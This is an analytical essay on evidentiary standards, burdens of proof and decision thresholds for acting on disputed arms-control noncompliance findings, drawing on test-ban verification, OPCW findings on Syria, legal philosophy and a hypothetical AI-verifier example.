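# Evidentiary thresholds and burdens of proof for acting on a disputed noncompliance finding

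## The steps from evidence to consequences in a compliance dispute

Each party to an arms control agreement commits to giving something up, such as a type of weapon or the freedom to test one, on the understanding that the other parties will do the same. A compliance dispute begins when one party suspects that another has broken that commitment. Courts play little part in resolving these disputes. Under most of these treaties, the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides consent, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification centre. So the parties, or a council that represents them, have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they accept a charge (the standard of proof) and which side loses if the evidence is not strong enough (the burden of proof).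 Both questions are harder to settle when the people who checked the evidence disagree about it.

A compliance dispute can move from evidence to consequences in five steps: monitoring, finding, determination, referral and consequences. Monitoring is the collection of data. A finding is a verifier's conclusion about the facts, and the verifier can be an international inspectorate, a government or an AI system. In a determination, an authorized body decides that those facts amount to noncompliance, meaning a breach serious enough to call for a formal response under the agreement. Referral sends the determination to a body that can impose consequences, such as the UN Security Council. Consequences range from a mild rebuke through economic sanctions to military force. Not all treaties use these terms, and some skip steps.

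### Who acts at each step

Gathering evidence and judging compliance are separate steps in this sequence. Edward Ifft's 2005 article *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" only for gathering data and "verification" only for a judgment, "made at the political level", on whether a party is complying. Ifft, a retired US State Department official and former deputy director of the American agency for on-site inspections, adds that in the field an inspection team may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This rule keeps the team's work less confrontational. It also exists because a judgment may need information that inspectors at one site on one day do not have.

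Unlike him, UNIDIR and VERTIC count data gathering as part of verification, as does popular usage. In this broader sense, a body can be called a verifier even if it has no authority to declare that a party broke the treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, contains an unusually full version of this sequence. Under its text (CTBTO, 2023), a technical secretariat supervises a worldwide network of seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations and gives every party the raw data and its own analysis. A party with concerns can ask the suspected state to explain, and that state has 48 hours to answer. It can also request an on-site inspection, citing the network's data, evidence from its own satellites and sensors, or both. An Executive Council of 51 states then has 96 hours to vote, and the inspection needs 30 votes in favour to go ahead.

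The inspectors report "factual findings". If they disagree among themselves, they may attach their differing observations to the report, and the inspected state may add its comments, so the evidence may well be in dispute by the time it reaches the Council. The treaty's article on verification has no rule for weighing a dissenting inspector's view against the others'. It directs the Council to address whether any noncompliance occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. Council decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all members, which is 34 votes. A determination would presumably count as a matter of substance, in which case it needs four more votes than approving an inspection does.

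After that, the Conference, where every party has a seat, can suspend an uncooperative state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures. It can also take the matter to the United Nations, and in an urgent case the Council can do so itself.

Most problems never reach that stage. According to Ifft, missed deadlines and incomplete declarations are so common that a zero-tolerance policy would catch many countries, including the United States. Treaty secretariat officials can raise such matters directly with the state concerned.

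In principle, each party to a treaty decides for itself whether the others comply. The United States insists on this, and the State Department regularly reports to Congress on compliance. In these reports it sometimes alleges a "violation", while international organisations generally use only the term "noncompliance". Few other states have the means to make their own assessments. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, is supposed to form a view on alleged technical activities in Iran. With little else to go on, smaller states rely on the inspectorate and the council.

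An agreement between two states has no such council. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions that meet in private, and Ifft judges these commissions generally effective. But their only members are the accuser and the accused. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a commission can deadlock when relations are poor or the two sides disagree about a particular charge, and that the accuser then has only unilateral measures, up to leaving the treaty. That government makes the finding and the determination and decides the consequences, possibly on evidence that only it has seen.

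### Where the disputes arise

Parties can contest any of the five steps. Disputes over monitoring are often about evidence that one side will not share. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors information that would incriminate the Iraqi government. Ifft writes that it failed to provide this, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information did not exist. Intelligence services have a standing reason to withhold evidence, since releasing a good photograph also reveals something about the capabilities of the camera.

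Analysts can reach different findings from the same data. They never agreed on whether a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a nuclear explosion, or whose it was. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground tests, the seismic readings from Soviet explosions were clear enough, but converting them into explosive yields was difficult. Ifft thinks the resulting American accusations of noncompliance may not always have been warranted.

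A determination also depends on what the treaty's words cover. Several disputes over the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty were about the words "debris" in the English text and "osadki" in the Russian, which have slightly different meanings but equal legal force. Under the comprehensive test ban, even clear evidence that a state is preparing a nuclear test would not show a breach, because the negotiators chose to prohibit only the explosion.

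The consequences also depend on whether the right body is acting and whether anyone will follow its decision. On 9 September 2026, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran, Russia and China responded that the decision lacked a legal basis. Russia and China can also veto any action by the Council, which makes such action unlikely.

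### False accusations and missed violations

A government that acts on uncertain evidence risks acting against a state that complied (a false accusation). If it holds back, it risks letting a state cheat without a response (a missed violation). The balance between these worries has shifted over time. Ifft writes that during the Cold War, overzealous enforcers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. In the same period, the Soviet Union was explaining away real breaches. When illegally produced anthrax escaped from a facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed people, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some in the West believed them. By 2005, Ifft saw the opposite of overzealousness, a reluctance to face inconvenient cases at all.

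With a given set of instruments, reducing false accusations usually means missing more violations, and vice versa. This is because evidence comes in degrees, and the observer has to choose how strong it must be before making an accusation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, complained about the habit of speaking of "detecting" a violation, as if the equipment gave a yes or no answer.

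That choice sets both the hit rate, which is how often the observer reports a violation when there is one, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports one when there is none. If the observer demands stronger evidence, false alarms fall, but so do hits, because some real violations leave only faint traces. If it demands less, both rise. An observer that reported a violation every time would never miss one, but it would also accuse every innocent party, and the treaty would collapse.

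O'Neill gives an example from test-ban monitoring. Suppose a seismic network flags suspicious events imperfectly, and the parties agree to drill for radioactivity at each flagged site. Drilling would bring false alarms close to zero, but the combined system might still miss some explosions because no one would drill where the network had failed to flag one.

Better information can reduce both missed violations and false accusations. A more sensitive network with the same rule for accusing may catch more nuclear tests and mistake fewer earthquakes for them. The observer still has to choose how much evidence to require with the new network, and reducing one kind of error further will still increase the other.

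A hit rate is therefore close to useless on its own. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that American intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" when the chance of detecting a violation was 90 to 100 percent. The rating did not include how often the same system would raise a false alarm.

A false alarm by the verifier also doesn't have to lead to a false accusation by the government. O'Neill's model merges the two mistakes because a single government both reads the evidence and brings the charge. When a separate body or a machine reads the evidence, a government can still disregard the alarm, ask for an inspection or wait for more data, so it has to make its own decision about how much evidence is enough to bring a charge.

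### An example: two rivals with an AI verifier each

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that makes it possible to quantify these errors. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run (the long calculation on specialised chips that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computation. A run above that threshold would be a breach unless its owner declared it and accepted monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A secretariat governed by both states would compare those records with chip inventories and request limited access to the site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

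Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says the case depends on both governments valuing warning of each other's progress enough to accept some monitoring. A state that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to sign. He also does not settle who would rule on ambiguous evidence.

In the next version of the example, each state relies on its own AI verifier, which reads the available evidence and reports either "violation" or "compliant". Each verifier detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of compliant cases. A case is one occasion on which the verifiers check a state's conduct. The prior probability of a violation, before either verifier has checked, is 10%. The numbers and the agreement are invented.

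Over 1,000 cases, a single verifier with these error rates would on average produce the following reports.

| What the state did | Verifier reports "violation" | Verifier reports "compliant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran an undeclared training run | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complied | 45 | 855 | 900 |

So 45 of the 135 alarms, one in three, would concern a state that had done nothing wrong. The share is this high, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because compliant cases outnumber violations nine to one. A government that treated every alarm as proof would catch 90 violations, miss ten, and make 45 false accusations.

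The example makes two important simplifications. Real evidence would come in degrees, as O'Neill insists, and a verifier that returns only a verdict discards most of that detail. The example also gives both states the same prior probability, 10%, although two rival governments would be unlikely to agree on that figure. O'Neill points out that two observers can rationally reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence because one expected cheating beforehand and the other did not. The shared prior removes that source of disagreement and leaves only the disagreement between the verifiers.

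If the two systems' errors were independent, which they may well not be, the systems would give opposite verdicts in about 100 of the 1,000 cases.

Suppose one of those cases concerns a data centre in one of the two countries. The other country's verifier reports "violation", while the host country's verifier, working from the same records, reports "compliant". There is no council of 51 states to vote on the dispute, and the secretariat answers to both governments. Acting on the first report could punish a state that kept its word, but waiting could let the run finish and the model spread. Daley notes that by then detection provides information but no longer a warning.

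## What a standard of proof is, and which ones international bodies use

If one verifier in the data-centre example reports a violation, and nobody has yet consulted the other, the chance that the violation is real is two in three. Whether that is enough depends on three rules that are easy to confuse: the standard of proof, the burden of proof, and the threshold for action, which is the probability of a violation above which a given response is better than not responding.

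A standard of proof and a government's threshold for acting can give different answers about the same alarm. Suppose the agreement requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which both governments take to mean about 75%, and puts the burden on the accuser. If the probability of a violation is 67%, the violation is not proved, so the accuser loses and the host state keeps its standing as a compliant party. If the burden were on the host, the host would lose, because the chance that it complied is only 33%. For the accusing government, asking to visit the site has few drawbacks and might be worthwhile at any probability above 10%, while leaving the agreement might be worthwhile only above 95%. It should therefore ask for the visit and stay in the agreement, even though it cannot prove a breach.

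An agreement can therefore have a single standard for declaring a breach, but each response needs its own threshold for action, which depends on how much harm the two kinds of error would do.

### The ladder of standards

Courts express standards of proof in words, and the usual phrases can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated six such phrases into percentages. For the phrases relevant here, the table gives the judges' average answer and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers varied around that average.

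| Standard | What the decision-maker must conclude | Typical use | Judges' average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A prudent person could believe the charge on this evidence | Arrests, UN inquiries | 49.7% (asked as "probable cause") | 16.6 points |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | The charge is more likely true than false | Most civil cases | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
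| Clear and convincing evidence | The charge is well above "more likely than not" | Some US fraud and parental rights cases | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Comfortable satisfaction | The evidence exceeds a balance of probabilities but may leave a reasonable doubt | Doping cases in sport | Not asked | Not asked |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal trials | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

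"Probable cause" is the American standard for an arrest or a search, and the US Supreme Court has described it as a reasonable ground for believing in guilt. Of the standards in the survey, it is the closest to the phrase that UN inquiries use. The judges disagreed widely about it. If their answers followed a bell curve, about a third of them put it below 33% or above 66%. On average they placed it less than five points below the balance of probabilities, although in law it does not require the charge to be more likely true than false.

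"Comfortable satisfaction" is a standard of proof from sports arbitration. It lies between the balance of probability and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but at no fixed point. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a panel must reach it "bearing in mind the seriousness of the allegation", so a more serious charge can require more evidence.

Jurors distinguish less sharply between standards of proof than judges do. In surveys that Rita Simon and Linda Mahan ran around 1970, which *Legal Standards By The Numbers* summarises, judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 8.9 out of 10 and the balance of probabilities at 6.1. Jurors put them at 7.9 and 7.3, so they saw little difference between the criminal and civil standards. Judges also disagreed with one another about proof beyond reasonable doubt. About a third equated it with 100% certainty, a third with 90 or 95%, and a third with 80%.

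Expressing a standard of proof as a probability seems to help jurors more than rewording it. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a 1990 review of experiments on jurors, found that jurors decided for the plaintiff less often under stricter standards when the instructions gave probabilities, but not when they gave only verbal definitions. Solan, in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, questions even the usual ranking of the standards, arguing that "clear and convincing" is in practice harder to satisfy than "beyond a reasonable doubt" because the usual instructions on doubt lead jurors to ask whether the defendant has offered an alternative story.

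All these respondents were American, and most had legal training or instructions from a court. Diplomats from different legal traditions would presumably disagree at least as much, which is a reason to be wary of a treaty that names a standard without explaining what it requires.

### What international courts and inquiries require

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) uses its strictest wording on proof for the gravest charges. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence to find Serbia responsible for genocide during the Bosnian war, and applied the same standard to whether the killers' acts were legally attributable to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

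The Court did not assign a number to either phrase. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or directed those who did, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it and to punish the perpetrators. The Court can draw inferences more freely when the accused state controls the territory where the evidence lies.

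UN commissions of inquiry, which investigate atrocities but cannot convict anyone, usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Commissions on Syria, Myanmar, South Sudan, Burundi, Eritrea and North Korea have all used it. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can act on a finding that inspectors cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, borrowed its standard from the UN commissions. When it began naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW (2020) defined reasonable grounds as a reliable body of information on which "an ordinarily prudent person" could reasonably believe that someone was involved. It added that an objective observer would reasonably conclude that a violation "was committed". But it also cites as a precedent the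 European Court of Human Rights' test for a lawful arrest, which requires only that a person "may have committed" an offence. A reader could therefore take the standard to mean anything from a well-founded suspicion to a considered belief.

### The OPCW's findings on Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction. Reports of chemical attacks continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who, and a joint body with the UN that did name perpetrators lost its mandate in November 2017. In June 2018 the Convention's members voted to give that task to the OPCW's own secretariat, which set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

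The team has no power to find a state in noncompliance or to hold anyone criminally responsible. In the terms used earlier, it makes findings and leaves determinations to the OPCW's members. This distinction is hard to maintain in public discussion. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a post on the blog The Trench, described the team's first report as the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

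That report concerned three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian jets dropped bombs containing the nerve agent sarin on 24 and 30 March, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on 25 March. The attacks affected at least 106 people. The team could not establish who gave the orders, and Syria had not let it visit the sites.

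Later reports applied the same standard and attributed chlorine attacks at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma two months later to the Syrian air force. The Douma attack killed 43 people, according to UN News, *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The fourth report, OPCW (2024), attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack at Marea to the Islamic State group. This is some evidence against the charge that the team would blame the government whatever it found.

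Russia set out its objections to the first report in a memorandum to the Security Council, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigations* (2020). It argued that the phrase "reasonable grounds" was itself an admission that the investigators had reached no unequivocal conclusion. It also complained that:

- the team worked remotely and relied on anonymous witnesses and on groups hostile to the government;
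- the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas, handed over samples in a third country months after the attacks, so nobody could be sure where they came from;
- Syria had given the OPCW its recipe for sarin, which others could have copied;
- the army was already winning around Ltamenah and had no need of chemical weapons, while its opponents stood to gain from staging an attack.

Syria categorically denied using chemical weapons. For another attack, at Kafr Zeita, its representatives argued that using them in an open valley would have served no military purpose.

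The argument from the wording is weak because a standard is a minimum, and the same phrase is used whether the evidence only just meets it or far exceeds it. The team described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole. In the case of Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court held in 2010 that requiring "the only reasonable conclusion" amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. So the OPCW named a low standard and then claimed to have met something close to the highest one. Its report would have been clearer if it had stated both the minimum it required and how far the evidence exceeded it.

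The complaint about the samples is more serious, because a lab can show that a fragment carries traces of sarin but not where someone picked it up. The team therefore looked for agreement between separate kinds of evidence, such as witness statements, videos and flight data. How much that agreement proves depends on how independent the sources are.

In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021, the members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. DW reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. This met the required two-thirds majority because abstentions did not count; if they had, the share in favour would have been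 64%. It was the first suspension since the organisation began work in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) does not state what standard of proof the members applied. One paragraph condemns attacks that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" Syria carried out. Two paragraphs later, the decision drops that qualification and treats Syria's "use of such chemical weapons" as a fact that "establishes" that it kept an undeclared stockpile. Members were free to find the evidence stronger than the team's phrase implied, but they gave no reasons for doing so. Syria called the decision illegitimate, and Russia objected in the Security Council that the decision broke with the organisation's practice of deciding by consensus, according to a UN account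 of the meeting.

The evidence improved after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new authorities gave the team access to the country and to documents, and the fifth report, OPCW (2026), attributed the chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 to a Syrian air force helicopter. It contains the team's most thorough test of the claim that opponents staged an attack. Photographs taken about 15 hours afterwards show the cylinder's broken brass valve with a red-brown colour that chlorine produces and that corrosion later covers, so nobody could have reused a cylinder from an earlier strike. The damage matched an impact at 120 metres per second, and nothing nearby was high enough to drop the cylinder from. Someone staging an attack would more likely have copied a known munition, but this one was of a design not seen before, which Syrian forces went on to use repeatedly.

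In May 2026, the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time, as Naharnet reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). This confirms that Syria's declaration was false and makes the attributions more plausible, although it does not show who bombed Ltamenah.

On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The members had originally made this conditional on Syria completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020. Syria had not done so, and 19 of 26 outstanding issues remained open, according to Abdulghany in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, one of the groups that Russia's memorandum called hostile to Damascus. The government now cooperated, and continuing to punish it would have achieved little,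 so the members lifted the penalty even though the evidence of past violations was stronger than ever.

### How probable, and how complete

Most of Russia's complaints were about what the investigators had not seen, which is a separate question from how strongly the evidence they had seen pointed to Syria. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the two in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), using "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. More evidence always adds weight, but it can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged.

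Suppose two alarms in the data-centre example each leave a 67% chance of a violation. The first rests on a single set of chip records. The second rests on chip records, electricity bills and a site visit, which conflict but together give 67%. In the first case, one more document might move the figure to 10% or to 95%, so a government with time to spare should look further before it accuses anyone. In the second, there is little left to find, and the government has to decide on the evidence it has.

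A high standard of proof does not guarantee complete evidence, because a small amount of evidence can point very strongly one way. An agreement could require specific checks before a determination, but a guilty state could then protect itself by blocking one of them. Syria kept the team out for years, and its ally then argued that an investigation without a visit was invalid. A sensible rule would require only evidence that investigators could still obtain and that would be informative. At Kafr Zeita, the team had permission to enter the country in 2025 but never reached the site, and judged that after nine years of damage a visit would have added little.

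### The proof paradox

Philosophers of law use a puzzle to question whether a high probability is enough for proof. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the other 501 climbed the fence. The organisers, who issued no tickets, sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. The chance that he climbed the fence is 50.1%, which satisfies the balance of probabilities. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the organisers should lose every case. Letting them win remains uncomfortable even if 90% or 99% of the spectators climbed the fence.

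Suppose a smuggler sold the same specialised machine to ten states, and his records show that nine of them used it to build weapons banned by a treaty, but not which nine. The probability that any one of the ten violated the treaty is 90%, which is about what judges mean by "beyond reasonable doubt". Yet few governments would vote to declare a particular buyer in breach on that basis.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argues that proof needs evidence with a causal link to the accused's own conduct. A man's climbing the fence causes a witness to report it, but the attendance figures have no such link to him. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The smuggler's records would look the same whichever buyer had stayed honest. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also give a practical reason for caring about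 this, which is that a state gains almost nothing by keeping its word if it faces punishment for what buyers like it usually do.

Martin Smith (2018) proposes a different test, under which evidence proves a charge only if there would have to be an explanation if the evidence turned out to be misleading. When a witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but none is needed if a randomly chosen spectator turns out to have paid, because everyone knew that 499 had.

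Another reply is that the organisers lose because their evidence is incomplete, and they could have looked for footage or witnesses. This seems right about many real cases, but it cannot be the whole answer, since most people still hesitate when told that no other evidence exists. Some philosophers conclude that the hesitation is a mistake. They argue that witnesses are often wrong, and that a court that trusts a witness who is right 80% of the time while rejecting a 90% statistic will convict more innocent people.

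Even if that last reply is correct about accuracy, the argument about incentives is strong for treaties, which exist to influence what states do. It also applies to AI verifiers. The alarm in the data-centre example passes Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's test, because a compliant host would have had a 95% chance of a "compliant" report. A government that reached the same 67% probability only from the host's past behaviour would have a much weaker case against it. But a bare statistic is good evidence for deciding where to send inspectors, and would justify visiting all ten of the smuggler's customers.

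### Whether graver charges need stronger proof

The ICJ's approach to genocide reflects a common view, which rests on something like this argument:

1. A standard of proof divides the risk of error between accuser and accused. Raising it protects more of the innocent and lets more of the guilty escape.
2. The graver the charge, the more a false finding harms the accused.
3. The harm from missing a real violation does not grow as quickly.
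4. So the graver the charge, the higher the standard should be.

Rarity is a separate reason for a similar conclusion. In a 2001 case, the English judge Lord Hoffmann remarked that it takes better evidence to show that an animal seen in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. The standard of proof is the same for both, but a lioness is much less likely to begin with. This reasoning holds only if the grave charge is unlikely in the circumstances. Baroness Hale replied in 2008 that if the animal is next to the lions' enclosure and the door is open, it may be more likely to be a lion than a dog. Similarly, a grave charge may not be unlikely when the state accused has a record of secret weapons programmes.

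The main argument is weakest at its third premise. The premise is plausible in a criminal court, where the harm is usually in the past and a lesser charge is often available. The *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja*, from a later genocide case at the ICJ, notes that international prosecutors sometimes avoided charging genocide because overlapping crimes were easier to prove. Bosnia had no such alternative, since the ICJ had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention. In arms control, the premise often fails. Accusing a state of having a secret nuclear weapon is grave because of what the weapon could do, so for graver accusations, the harm from missing a real violation rises along with the harm from a false accusation. If the harm from missing a violation rises faster, acting on weaker evidence is justified when the danger is greater.

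In its 2007 genocide judgment, the Court had to be fully convinced before it could hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide. But it held that a state's duty to try to prevent genocide begins as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A state that waited for conclusive proof would have acted only after the killing was over.

A high standard for declaring a breach is compatible with a low threshold for responses that protect others and do little harm to an innocent state. The 90-day demand to Syria was one such response. It did Syria much less harm than sanctions would have, and when Syria failed to comply, the other members could establish that failure without working out who had dropped a cylinder from a helicopter. Such responses are possible only if the agreement provides them and states can use them without a formal determination. Even then, the accused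 state may treat a request for access as an accusation.

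## How the costs of error set the threshold for action

The 10% threshold for visiting the data centre and the 95% threshold for leaving the agreement both come from comparing the cost of a false accusation with the cost of a missed violation. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a cost.

### Four outcomes and one formula

O'Neill starts with a government that must either accuse another state or stay silent. The other state has either cheated or complied, so there are four possible outcomes, and the government puts a value on each.

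| | The other state cheated | The other state complied |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse | V1 | V2 |
| Stay silent | V3 | V4 |

Let P be the probability that the other state cheated. Accusing it is worth V1 if it cheated and V2 if it did not, while silence is worth V3 if it cheated and V4 if it did not. On average, accusing is worth P × V1 + (1 − P) × V2, and silence is worth P × V3 + (1 − P) × V4. The government should accuse when accusing is worth more on average.

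Two differences between these values are enough to find the threshold. If the other state cheated, silence leaves the government worse off than accusing by V1 − V3. Call this M, the extra cost of a missed violation. If the other state complied, accusing leaves the government worse off than silence by V4 − V2. Call this F, the extra cost of a false accusation. The government should then accuse when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which rearranges to:

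P > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, the harm of a false accusation, to M, the harm of a missed violation. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 75%.

M counts only the harm that the response would prevent, not all the harm that the violation does. The difference mattered under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate, reviewed six Soviet violations that the US government had listed and judged none of them militarily significant. In one, the Soviets briefly parked missiles outside two sites where they were due to destroy them. In another, they refused for ten days to let American inspectors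 x-ray missiles leaving a factory. Over the same period the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. Leaving the treaty would have put that destruction at risk, so M was negative for that response, and even complete certainty about the violations would not have justified it. The formula works only when M and F are both positive.

O'Neill also distinguishes ambiguity, which is doubt about the facts, from ambivalence, which is doubt about what to do. A government that thinks a violation is 50% likely is about as unsure of the facts as it can be, but if its threshold for acting is 10%, it has no reason to hesitate. American officials in the 1980s wanted verification systems that left as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill thought they should have looked at the consequences of their decisions instead.

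### Three responses to one alarm

Each possible response to an alarm has its own F and M. The ratios below are invented, but they follow a plausible pattern.

| Response | F : M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Request access to the data centre | 1 : 9 | 1/10 = 10% |
| Suspend the other state's benefits under the agreement | 3 : 2 | 3/5 = 60% |
| Leave the agreement | 19 : 1 | 19/20 = 95% |

A visit causes an innocent host some disruption and may reveal a few commercial secrets, but it could expose a real violation while there is still time to stop it. Suspending benefits harms an innocent host more and invites retaliation. Leaving destroys a valuable agreement if the host complied. If the host cheated, leaving achieves little more than suspension, and the accuser loses its own monitoring rights.

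The 67% probability after a single alarm is therefore high enough to justify suspending benefits as well as a visit.

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing, but a third option may be better than both. In the units of the table, suspending benefits at once gains 2 in two-thirds of cases and loses 3 in the rest, for an average gain of one-third. Suppose the government visits first, and the visit reliably reveals the truth at negligible cost. The government then suspends benefits only if the host cheated, and gains an average of 1.33, minus any loss from the delay. Immediate suspension is better only if the delay would erase more than three-quarters of that 1.33, which could happen if a training run were days from finishing.

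### The same rule in criminal law

The American law professor John Kaplan proposed the same rule for trials in 1968. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* presents it, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Substituting M for Dg and F for Di gives F / (F + M).

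The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of about 91% for conviction, if it means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* uses a ratio of nineteen to one, which gives the same 95% threshold as for leaving the agreement.

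Many lawyers dislike this way of thinking about trials. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that courts should not generally use mathematical methods, even if they made verdicts more accurate, because they conflict with other values of the legal process. This objection has some force when a council of states formally declares a breach, since the declaration is partly a public judgment of blame, but much less when a government is deciding privately whether to ask for a visit.

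### How prior beliefs change the decision

The threshold is a probability, so the government still has to turn a verifier's report into one. Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the state cheated than if it complied. The AI verifier in the example raises an alarm in 90% of violations and 5% of compliant cases, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the prior probability of cheating is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 18 raises them to 2 to 1, a 67% probability that the state cheated. A "compliant" report would instead lower the probability from 10% to about 1.2%.

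Governments that agree about everything except the prior can reach different decisions from the same alarm.

| Prior probability | After one alarm | Request access? | Suspend benefits? | Leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | Yes | No | No |
| 5% | 49% | Yes | No | No |
| 10% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30% | 89% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50% | 94.7% | Yes | Yes | No, narrowly |

Two honest governments can accept the same error rates for the verifier and the same costs for each mistake, yet differ on how likely a violation was before the alarm. If one starts at 5% and the other at 10%, the first should keep the benefits in place after the alarm and the second should suspend them. The decision changes at a prior of about 8%, and nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. All five governments in the table would ask for access, so a response with a low threshold is easier to agree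 on.

A strong prior can also overwhelm the evidence. In *Comment on Laudan*, Koppl (2018) criticises the philosopher Larry Laudan's proposal to convict repeat offenders at a probability of about 70%. If a defendant's record alone made jurors 80% sure of guilt, they would convict even when the rest of the evidence pointed mildly towards innocence. Similarly, a government that began 80% sure that its rival was cheating would suspend benefits even if the evidence was almost three times as likely to come from a compliant state as from a cheating one.

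Courts often deal with this by keeping a defendant's record from the jury, but a government cannot forget what it knows about a rival. An agreement could instead require the evidence from the case at hand to reach a minimum likelihood ratio, in addition to any threshold for the overall probability, so that reputation alone could never establish a breach.

### Kaplow's challenge

Kaplan's rule for deciding whether to act treats the accused's conduct as fixed. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that people adjust their conduct to the rule. If a court accepts weaker evidence, it deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless acts that look like harmful ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. In arms control, a state might give up a vaccine plant because it resembles a weapons facility, or refuse to sign the agreement at all.

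Kaplow would set the standard of proof by asking what happens when a court lowers it slightly. The answer depends on how much the change raises the risk of punishment for people who do harm and for people who do not, and on how many in each group would act differently as a result. It also depends on how much society gains from each harmful act prevented and loses from each harmless act discouraged. These factors do not include the probability that a particular defendant committed the harmful act.

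Counting correct and incorrect accusations can be a misleading way to judge an agreement. If an agreement deterred every violation, it would have achieved exactly what the parties wanted, yet any accusation under it would be false. A stricter standard of proof can even produce more false findings. It makes harmless activity safer, so there may be more such activity to mistake for a violation.

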